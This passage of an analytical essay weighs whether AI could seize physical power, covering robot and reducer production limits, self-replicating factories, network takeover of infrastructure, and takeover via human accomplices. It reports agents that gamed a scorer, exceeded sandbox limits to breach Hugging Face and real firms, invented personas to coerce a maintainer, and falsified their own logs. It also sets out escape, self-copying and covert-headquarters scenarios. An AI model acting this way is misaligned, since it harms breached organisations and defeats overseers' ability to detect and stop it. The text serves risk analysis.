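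Components could also limit production, and the scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation at a joint. Denain and Rivière's example humanoid needs six planetary reducers, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four of another type, of which it makes about 2 million. These supplies would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times present output, but only if no one else bought any. Robots with more dexterous hands would need more reducers.

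Thirtyfold growth takes 4.9 doublings, and reaching production of 10 million a year takes 9.3. The table shows how long each would take at different speeds.

| Doubling time of production | Years to 500,000 humanoids a year | Years to 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (humanoids, 2022–2025) | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 1 year (Binder's rough figure for a whole economy) | 5 | 9 |
| 3 years (average over all types of robot) | 15 | 28 |

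The three-year figure is a poor guide to humanoids because it averages them with mature products such as robot vacuum cleaners and factory arms. The six-month figure isn't much better, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière point out that the same trend would produce about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which they don't believe will happen.

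They prefer to look at how quickly production has grown in emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, compared with 1.25-fold a year before it. If robots became useful enough to cause a similar surge in demand at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer suppliers expand aggressively. The 500,000 limit is therefore temporary. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't need clean rooms.

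The plausible range implies that humanoid production would double about every seven months from 2025, even without help from robots. This is faster than Binder's economy grows, but the two results are compatible because a small industry can grow very quickly by taking steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy, as aircraft makers did in the war. Once robots and their factories make up a large part of the economy, there is nowhere left to take these resources from, and Binder's slower rate applies.

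Building ten million humanoid robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, not counting suppliers' workers. They largely set aside the work robots could do themselves, which they expect to matter only after people have deployed a great many robots.

### The parts a factory can't make

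A factory that copies itself must also make its own reducers or get them elsewhere. Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-replicating factory can make. It was central to a NASA study in the summer of 1980, in which engineers designed a factory for the Moon. They imagined landing a "seed" of about 100 tonnes, which would mine the lunar soil and build a copy of itself within a year. The seed would make most of the copy's mass and import the small remainder, including electronics, from Earth.

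That remainder can limit how fast the factories multiply. Suppose each factory weighs 100 tonnes, has 95% closure and can copy itself in a year, so every copy needs 5 tonnes of imports. A ship brings 50 tonnes a year. The number of factories doubles every year until it reaches 16 after four years, but from then on the ship carries enough for only ten new factories a year. After ten years there are 76 factories, compared with 1,024 if imports were unlimited.

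Raising closure to 99% would still leave only 264 factories after ten years, and growth would stop being exponential only a little later. If the ship stopped coming, the factories could make copies only until their stock ran out. Measuring closure by weight also understates the problem, because a robot's chips weigh almost nothing but are the part that needs a supply chain spread over several continents.

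In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could invest more in them. The reader was not convinced that extra spending could rapidly expand an industry with such complexity and long lead times. Binder had not examined chips in detail, and in a later part of the series he accepted that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does.

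The reader has the stronger argument, because a table in dollars can't show whether a particular machine is irreplaceable. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so in effect he assumes that American machinery makers could supply the equipment that American chip factories buy abroad, including ASML's lithography machines. The assumption hardly changes the totals, but a self-replicating economy without those machines would need another way to make its chips. Older chips are easier to make, and a robot economy might manage with them if its software became efficient enough.

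Binder answers a similar worry about labour. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed, because the people robots had replaced elsewhere could move to the remaining task. His argument fails if an AI has killed the workers, and it is weaker for jobs that take a long time to learn, such as specialist work in a chip factory.

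### What the fast estimates assume

Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do and could operate robots well enough to replace manual workers. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers, or roughly $7,500 per worker replaced. In a pessimistic case, robots and computing cost ten times as much, and the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1, so his result doesn't depend much on the price of robots.

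Today's robots fail even that test by a wide margin. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, runs 26 hours a week like the one at BMW, and works at half a person's speed, the most that UBTech claims for its own. It would do about a third of a full-time worker's job, so replacing one worker would take around $300,000 worth of robots, forty times Binder's central figure. Better software might close much of this gap, if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains. Even then, Lee expects ten to twenty years between a working prototype and mass use.

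The gap between automating cognitive and physical work could also last longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains an illustrative example in which computers take over cognitive tasks after 11.5 years and physical tasks only after about 92. In between, wages settle at about half of income. The long wait results largely from the assumption that physical tasks need much more computing power.

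Economists disagree about what happens if automation remains incomplete. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if machines did no research. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) emphasises weak links, the tasks that machines do badly and hold back everything else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that AI will improve explosively, but forecasts economic growth lower by orders of magnitude. Much of this dispute is about whether full automation will happen. Binder calls the usual forecast of slow growth an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen.

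In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A user who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought, rightly, it seems, that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had revealed very little about how likely it is.

Permits could slow construction more than the building work itself. The fastest version of Binder's calculation assumes no regulatory delays and robot crews that match the quickest building projects on record. He expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it, because a state that banned robot factories would lose the profits to its neighbour. That is a good reason to think some state would allow them, but a robot economy confined to a few permissive places would need to get its materials and chips locally or import them, and other governments could refuse to sell.

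Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only slightly. Copper is one of the harder cases, but aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Oil is the exception, because Binder estimates that building four times the present stock of capital would largely exhaust it. If the economy ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, doubling would take about a year and a half. A reader objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough, and Binder agreed.

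Binder's minimal solar power system uses thin panels that need to last only one year. It would supply enough energy for the economy to double in ten days to a month. This is a limit set by the energy sector alone, not a forecast, and the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder's table suggests that the world would use up its known reserves of caesium and iodine after a few doublings of its power supply, unless engineers found substitutes.

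The assumption about investment may be the hardest to judge. For years, people would have to spend half or more of their output on machines that make machines instead of consuming it. Binder thinks competition would force them to. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. Countries have spent this way before because they feared falling behind a military rival, but never across an entire economy in peacetime.

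An AI that already controlled the factories would not have to persuade investors or wait for permits, but it could start only with the robots people had built. In Binder's model, energy production cannot double within the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvests everything it can.

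## Could an AI seize infrastructure through computer networks?

An AI that could not build its own power stations and data centres might try to take over the ones people have built. Computers control much of this equipment, and an AI agent can attack a computer without a body. Unlike Skynet, a real system would have to break in, and even then it would be far from able to operate the equipment.

"Seizing" a power station could mean four different things:

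1. Breaking in means gaining access that the owners did not give.
2. Disrupting means stopping the equipment or damaging it.
3. Operating means making the equipment do useful work for the intruder, day after day.
4. Holding means continuing to operate it while the owners try to take it back.

An AI takeover would require keeping control of infrastructure after breaking in, at least of the equipment the AI itself runs on. The difficulty depends on the target. An intruder who can run any command on a computer can already operate it, but a power grid also has switches that people can turn by hand.

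### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, says the American government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The hackers used stolen login details to open circuit breakers remotely at three regional electricity companies within half an hour. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

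The hackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, by an early count, according to SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. The companies could not simply take back remote control, because the hackers had corrupted software inside the control equipment. Staff at the substations switched to manual operation and restored the supply, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* describes. Two months later the companies were still running under constraints, according to ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial equipment security.

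The hackers broke into the grid, disrupted it and briefly operated its breakers, but they never ran it. They lost the substations within hours because staff could reach the switches in person. To hold the substations, the hackers would have needed someone on site to keep the staff out. An AI would need robots or human allies to do that.

The attack did not fully test whether hackers could keep control of a grid, since they may not have been trying to. CCDCOE thinks they were most likely trying out a remote attack. Manual recovery depends on crews who know how to do it and equipment that still allows it, so a grid that had replaced its crews with software would be easier to keep control of. An AI would have less use for a blackout than a hostile state would, because the AI itself needs electricity.

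### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

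The agents apparently wanted only to get their answers past a scoring program. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had quickly worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they believed the program would also check how they had got it. METR thinks they hoped to fool this check and went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about it. OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check.

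Other accounts give a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still names the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR's account is more specific and probably better, since it draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But METR's investigators, including Cotra, had only six days on site and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

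For about two days, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and they took complete control of at least one. They obtained some private data, along with passwords and keys for databases and cloud accounts. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced three days later that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI mentions no attempt to copy a model onto Hugging Face's machines or to lock its staff out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

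Agents were active inside OpenAI's own network for much longer. One left the first message on May 12. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by July 8 agents had regained internet access and set up another message board. Between July 13 and July 19, they gained full administrator access on a research cluster, a group of linked servers. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the runs. It later quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

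These agents came closest to holding a system against its owner when they regained access after the clean-up. This looks more like a repeat of the earlier intrusion than resistance, because OpenAI had given the same model similar tasks in similar environments. It should still worry anyone who plans to deal with such an intruder by cleaning the machine and starting again.

The message board also let a project continue after the agents working on it had stopped running. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and agents close to the end of their runs volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chances but inform the rest. METR thinks that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But the agents also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the attack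 was "clearly unethical" and left. Still, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

### Breaches that the victims had missed

The attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into a total of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were looking for hidden data on what they took to be a practice network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. That is about one run in 23,500, but the rate means little without knowing how many of the runs had a working connection.

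Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs, it took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it eventually identified the company as real but carried on.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its network. The registry's automatic checks removed the package. Mythos 5 had at one point reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

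The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the application as real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but admits that three isolated cases can't show that they do.

Anthropic says that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic was judging its own products, although it was also discussing an outside review with METR. The models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords. The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything, which is perhaps the most useful finding.

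In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents it had deliberately given internet access had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI was testing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its *Incident Report* records 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

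In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of its closed test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI concedes that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on an alert person, not a technical barrier.

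### From the test range to a real network

Test scores don't easily show what an agent could do to a real network. Before the July attack, OpenAI's models had found a correct answer to 700 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 78%. That figure includes every task that any of the models ever solved, so it is not the success rate of a typical attempt. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw is unusable in 30% to 40% of the tasks. If both figures are right, models solved at least 8% to 18% of the tasks some other way. Part of the score would then reflect cheating, which is also a hacking skill, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

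Real networks can be harder to attack than simulated ones. They may have security staff who remove intruders, and they have users who become suspicious, like the maintainer in AISI's case. They can also be easier to attack if they have weak passwords, as the victims' networks did in Anthropic's case.

Testers also switch off safeguards to find the most a model can do. OpenAI found that running its models in the set-up ChatGPT customers use could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it would not help against a stolen or downloaded model run without those protections. OpenAI expects freely available models to reach comparable abilities soon.

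No published account of these incidents describes an agent operating an industrial control system, the kind of computer that opens breakers in a substation or runs pumps in a waterworks. An agent that got into one would be in about the same position as the hackers in Ukraine when they opened the breakers. Keeping a grid running is harder than shutting it down, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

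The AI could keep control of computers more easily if it could copy itself to new ones. It would have to obtain its own weights, find somewhere to run them, pay or steal to keep running, and avoid discovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a review of the evidence, found that models could do only parts of this. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, did well on tasks that involved obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps varied more. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights.

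Test results for a model with partial ability can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose a model must complete five steps to copy itself and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. It completes all five in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of attempts. If it can make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once is 98%. The success rate in a test therefore matters less than whether people would detect a failed attempt.

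Identity checks may already be a weaker barrier than they were in February. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, all of which failed, and then found a way to register without one. Opening an email account is much easier than renting a data centre, but the model kept trying other methods after a check blocked it.

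### Could people just switch it off?

Critics reply that a rogue AI still runs on computers that belong to somebody, and the owner can disconnect them. LeCun made a similar point in 2019 when he said that a misbehaving machine would remain open to physical attack. The summer's incidents strongly support this reply, because the agents stopped every time people decided to cut them off. No agent had secured a machine, a power supply or a copy of itself that its operators could not reach.

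But people have to know that there is something to switch off. The table shows how long that took.

| Whose systems | Activity began | What ended or exposed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 | 2 |
| Targets of AISI's agents | July 25 | An alert on July 28 led AISI to stop its runs | 3 |
| OpenAI's research network | May 12 | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop its runs | 68 |
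| Anthropic's three victims | April, in the earliest case | Anthropic began to review its records on July 23 | at least 84 |

(Anthropic's figure is the time for which a break-in went undiscovered. The agent itself had finished long before.)

OpenAI was slow to respond even though one of its teams had seen forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

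A rough rule shows why the delay matters if a model can copy itself. Let L be the number of days an average copy runs before somebody shuts it down, and T the number of days it takes to set up another. Each copy then leaves behind

R = L / T

new copies, and their number grows if R is above 1, as in an epidemic. Against defenders who react in two days, as Hugging Face did, each copy would have to reproduce in less than two days. If they took 68 days, one success in two months would be enough. Copies of a large model would probably be easier to spot than ordinary intruders, because each needs a server full of expensive chips and somebody gets the bill. That should make L shorter, although a thief using a big company's cloud account might go unnoticed for a while.

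An AI could also lengthen L by hiding its actions. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts it studied, about 7%, recording one action when they had taken another. These were small trials, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not the staff. Still, an operator who relies on such records to decide when to shut an AI down may act too late.

Defenders who know about an intruder may still not be ready to act. Somani, Friedman and colleagues argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that comprehensive emergency plans could reduce the danger. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, after its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants the shutdown to be automatic. The rule works on the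 company's own computers, but somebody else would have to find a copy running elsewhere.

### The international report's verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that "current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". This conclusion refers to severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it predates the attack on Hugging Face by five months.

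Later events have weakened some of their reasons. They wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but in July hundreds of agents kept a joint project going for days by sharing notes. They also wrote that models that try to undermine oversight typically fail in basic ways or get caught. Anthropic's models broke into companies that did not notice, although the models weren't trying to undermine oversight.

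The argument about persistence has held up better. The February report found a large gap between copying files in a laboratory and surviving a determined effort to shut a system down, and none of the summer's incidents clearly closed that gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated in August that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the February report for this claim, so it should not count as an independent assessment made after the attack.

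OpenAI sounded more worried the same month, writing that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The two statements can both be true, because the international report was describing a situation that nobody could end, while OpenAI was describing an incident that it had ended by stopping programs on its own computers. The attack therefore did not test whether people could stop a model that had already moved to someone else's computers.

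## Could an AI take power by relying on people instead of robots?

The hackers in Ukraine lost control of the substations because they had nobody on site to keep the staff out, and the agents of 2026 stopped when people cut them off. An AI with human helpers would be harder to remove. A helper can sign a lease, guard a door or flip a switch by hand. The AI might pay its helpers, deceive them, threaten them or persuade them, and they could build the robots that later replaced them. How well this answers the objection that AI has no hands depends on how many people it would need and whether they would know what they were helping with.

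### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI could win without being cleverer than people, whereas Bostrom and others had imagined an AI clever enough to invent weapons nobody could resist. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he asked readers to picture a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argued that we would worry about them, so we should worry about a similar number of AI systems without bodies.

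The number comes from the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Let C be the number of arithmetic operations used in training, r the number per second that one copy needs, and t the number of seconds in a year. The computation that went into training could then run

N = C / (r · t)

copies for a year. Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ a second. That gives about 320 million copies, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population.

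The result depends heavily on the size of the training run and the computing power each copy needs. The table repeats the calculation for smaller training runs, and for copies that need ten times as much computing power. The higher requirement is the central estimate in the Cotra report that Karnofsky used. GPT-4's figure and the two below it come from Kokotajlo and Alexander, in *AI 2027*.

| Operations used in training | Example | Copies at 10¹⁴ a second | Copies at 10¹⁵ a second |
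|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 10²⁷ | Best public model of late 2025 in the scenario | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| 10²⁸ | Largest run its new data centres could manage | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10³⁰ | Karnofsky's assumption | 320 million | 32 million |

Karnofsky's training run would be 50,000 times the size of GPT-4's, and companies may not have come much closer to that size lately. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. This guess is very uncertain because companies no longer publish the size of their training runs.

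If AI reaches human level with a much smaller training run, the same calculation gives far fewer copies. Karnofsky noted that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later, which implies they would be smaller if it arrived earlier. If training took 10²⁸ operations, there would be about as many copies of the first human-level AI as there are people in the American armed forces. That is still a lot of skilled workers, but far too few to rival humanity.

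Two other changes complicate the calculation. The total computing power that AI companies own has kept growing roughly as expected, even if their largest training runs have not, so a company could now run more copies than the size of its largest training run suggests. The computation needed to run each copy is also no longer roughly fixed, since current models can use much more of it on a hard problem than on an easy one.

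Karnofsky regards the first few hundred million copies as a starting point. He thinks there might soon be billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. But more copies don't bring a proportional increase in power. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of one system run at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working around the clock. They speed up progress in AI algorithms only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Copies that needed factories or laboratories would also have to wait for people.

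### A headquarters in somebody else's name

People could still attack or unplug the data centres that ran the AIs, however many copies there were. Karnofsky therefore describes how the AIs might obtain an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it.

In his account, companies run more and more AIs because they are profitable. For a long time the AIs mostly behave, just as people planning a revolution avoid attacks on the government that are bound to fail. A few are caught stealing or lying, but people keep using AI. Meanwhile, some AIs recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise to treat them well once the AIs are in charge. They give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent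 servers and buy land. The resulting headquarters belongs to a person on paper, so the authorities have little reason to investigate it.

The AIs might also use a company's own servers as a headquarters while faking evidence that they were working for the company. If they already operated drones, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. Once they had a base, they could spread across several sites and help manufacture robots with hidden back doors. Karnofsky thinks people might then hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. When the base was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join in. People could shut those AIs down, but would then lose the use of their own machines.

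He doesn't think keeping AI scarce would solve the problem. If people used only a small part of the world's computers for human-level AI, one escaped system could rent some of the others through a few allies, and the operation would look like a small financial firm.

The events of 2026 support parts of this account. About 700 agents, most of them copies of one model, worked together against Hugging Face, and METR found agents falsifying records of what they had done. Yet companies kept selling agents, as Karnofsky had expected. There is much less evidence for the part about human allies. Nobody has reported that the agents in these incidents gained a knowing accomplice. In AISI's worst case, an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer, who still refused.

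Karnofsky's argument also depends heavily on the premise that the AIs share one aim. Several hundred million copies pursuing it together would be a terrifying opponent, but if they were working for thousands of different customers, they would be closer to a labour force. He says he is leaving the question of why AIs would attack for another essay.

### When governments build the robots

In AI 2027, the AI hardly needs secret accomplices, because governments build the robot economy for it. The scenario's lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It has two endings, and in the one where the United States refuses to slow down, events run as follows:

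1. By October 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, have evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks it to the press. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.
2. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. By December it is advising members of Congress, the cabinet and military leaders.
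3. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons. A Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most rules and an AI plans production.
4. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come for the high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.
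5. In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The AIs have secretly designed it to serve themselves.
6. By late 2029 the zones have spread around the world. A few niche industries still sell things to the robot economy, and everybody else either pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income. Consensus-1 turns on people in 2030.

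In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future, but robots don't replace them until about two years later. During those two years, the AI depends on millions of workers who could ruin its plans by walking off the job. They keep working because, as far as they know, they have good jobs in a patriotic industry.

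An AI that pays people through a lawful employer doesn't have to win them over, because people with different beliefs already work for the same company. This weakens the argument that AI's dependence on people protects people from it. AI Impacts, for example, doubted that an AI could win over experts all over the world who hold different beliefs.

Agent-5 has to win the trust of the people at the top. It lobbies, plays office politics, gives better advice than anyone else, and makes sure that the committee sees reassuring evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately avoid giving it the power to talk anybody into anything. They think the plot would work even if it were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too confident, since Agent-5 also has to hide its disloyalty from everyone who tests it. But the officials want to believe it, and fear of China gives them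 a reason to stop questioning it.

The fictional committee's vote in October 2027 is the step that people could most easily get right. When OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authority, it shelved the release. But OpenAI was deciding whether to sell a model, while the committee had to decide whether to stop using one that did most of the company's research. Stopping would mean giving up much more, with a rival close behind.

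The scenario's physical steps are very fast. Robot production reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière thought that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible only by the end of 2030, even if demand surged at the end of 2027. Some of the scenario's robots would be simpler than humanoids, and a superintelligent planner might do better than human managers. But finding enough gearboxes would be harder than planning to triple the speed of construction.

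### How the scenario has aged

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures Project checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the descriptive predictions were on track. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had forecast. Scores on a leading coding test and the speed-up that AI gave to AI research both grew more slowly than forecast.

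In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the change to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If later events followed at the same intervals, robots would make people obsolete around 2032 instead of 2029. Individual forecasts for fully automated coding were later still, with Kokotajlo's median in 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's in the early 2030s.

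This is a respectable record, but it covers only the least surprising part of the story. The predictions for 2025 concerned software, money and computers, so they don't test whether an AI could capture a government or whether robots could build factories.

The AI 2027 team did not claim that events would unfold exactly as in its scenario. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague forecast is more likely to come true, but he thought working through specific events was useful even if any particular one was unlikely. The scenario is best read as showing that the steps can fit together, and each step still needs its own evidence.

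In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gets money and uses people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. It then releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors come to rely on AI for treatment and robots for labour, so they help build the machines that will replace them. As in *AI 2027*, the AI keeps people around until it can manage without them. But Sable takes a much greater physical risk, because it injures the workers it still needs to run power stations and chip factories. If the disease killed more people than planned, or the wrong ones, Sable could lose the industry that kept it running. An AI that could get the same robots by offering good wages would have little reason to take that risk.

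### How many accomplices would be enough?

Cotra has suggested milestones that come before full self-sufficiency. An AI population might still need people, but fewer of them, and it matters whether they have to be experts. In a conversation with Lee, she described a thousand unskilled workers with head-mounted cameras and earpieces, following the AI's instructions. Both agreed that something like this could come well before full automation. Lee thought it might be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. However, he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

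Cotra worries most about the stage when an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, few enough to coerce or win over. Lee doubts this stage will matter. He argued that if an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, it could instead use bad robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

An AI might be able to take power with very few accomplices long before it could survive without everyone else. In Karnofsky's account, a few allies sign leases and open bank accounts while other people keep running the power stations for their own reasons. The AI's dependence on tens of millions of workers would be a good reason not to kill them, but it would not stop the AI from ruling them.

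A large conspiracy also tends to leak. Suppose that each person who knows the plan has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that n people all keep the secret for a year is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| People who know | If 1 in 1,000 would talk | If 1 in 10,000 would talk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% |
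| 1 million | practically zero | practically zero |

These rates are invented and probably too favorable to the conspirators. Coerced people have a strong reason to talk as soon as they feel safe, and the AI would also have to approach some people who would refuse. So the objection that mass cooperation is hard to get and easy to notice is very strong against a plan that needs thousands of people to knowingly betray humanity.

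This argument is much weaker if the helpers don't know about the plan. The formula counts only people who understand the plan, and in *AI 2027* almost nobody does. Even exposure may not stop the AI. The scenario's whistleblower gets the story into the *New York Times*, but this leads only to a new committee. People who keep warning about Agent-5 look like cranks because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. An accomplice who came forward would need evidence that convinced people who were making a great deal of money from the AI.

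### When armies depend on AI

An AI would have no use for secret helpers if countries had already given it control of their weapons. Cotra places this at the end of a longer series of milestones on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to output in some field if all the people disappeared from it. In farming today, output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't farm on their own. She then defines three thresholds:

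- Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone could produce anything at all, however badly.
- Parity is the point at which removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would increase output, because they only get in the way. Chess has reached it.

Cotra applies the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power plants and everything else AI needs. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn new skills from far less data, so she thinks automating production would mainly mean installing them and building enough robots.

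She argues that AI that reached supremacy in production would have mastered so much physical and scientific work that people would be useless in almost any physical contest, including war. Every country would then rely wholly on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. This stage would come well after AI could first survive without people.

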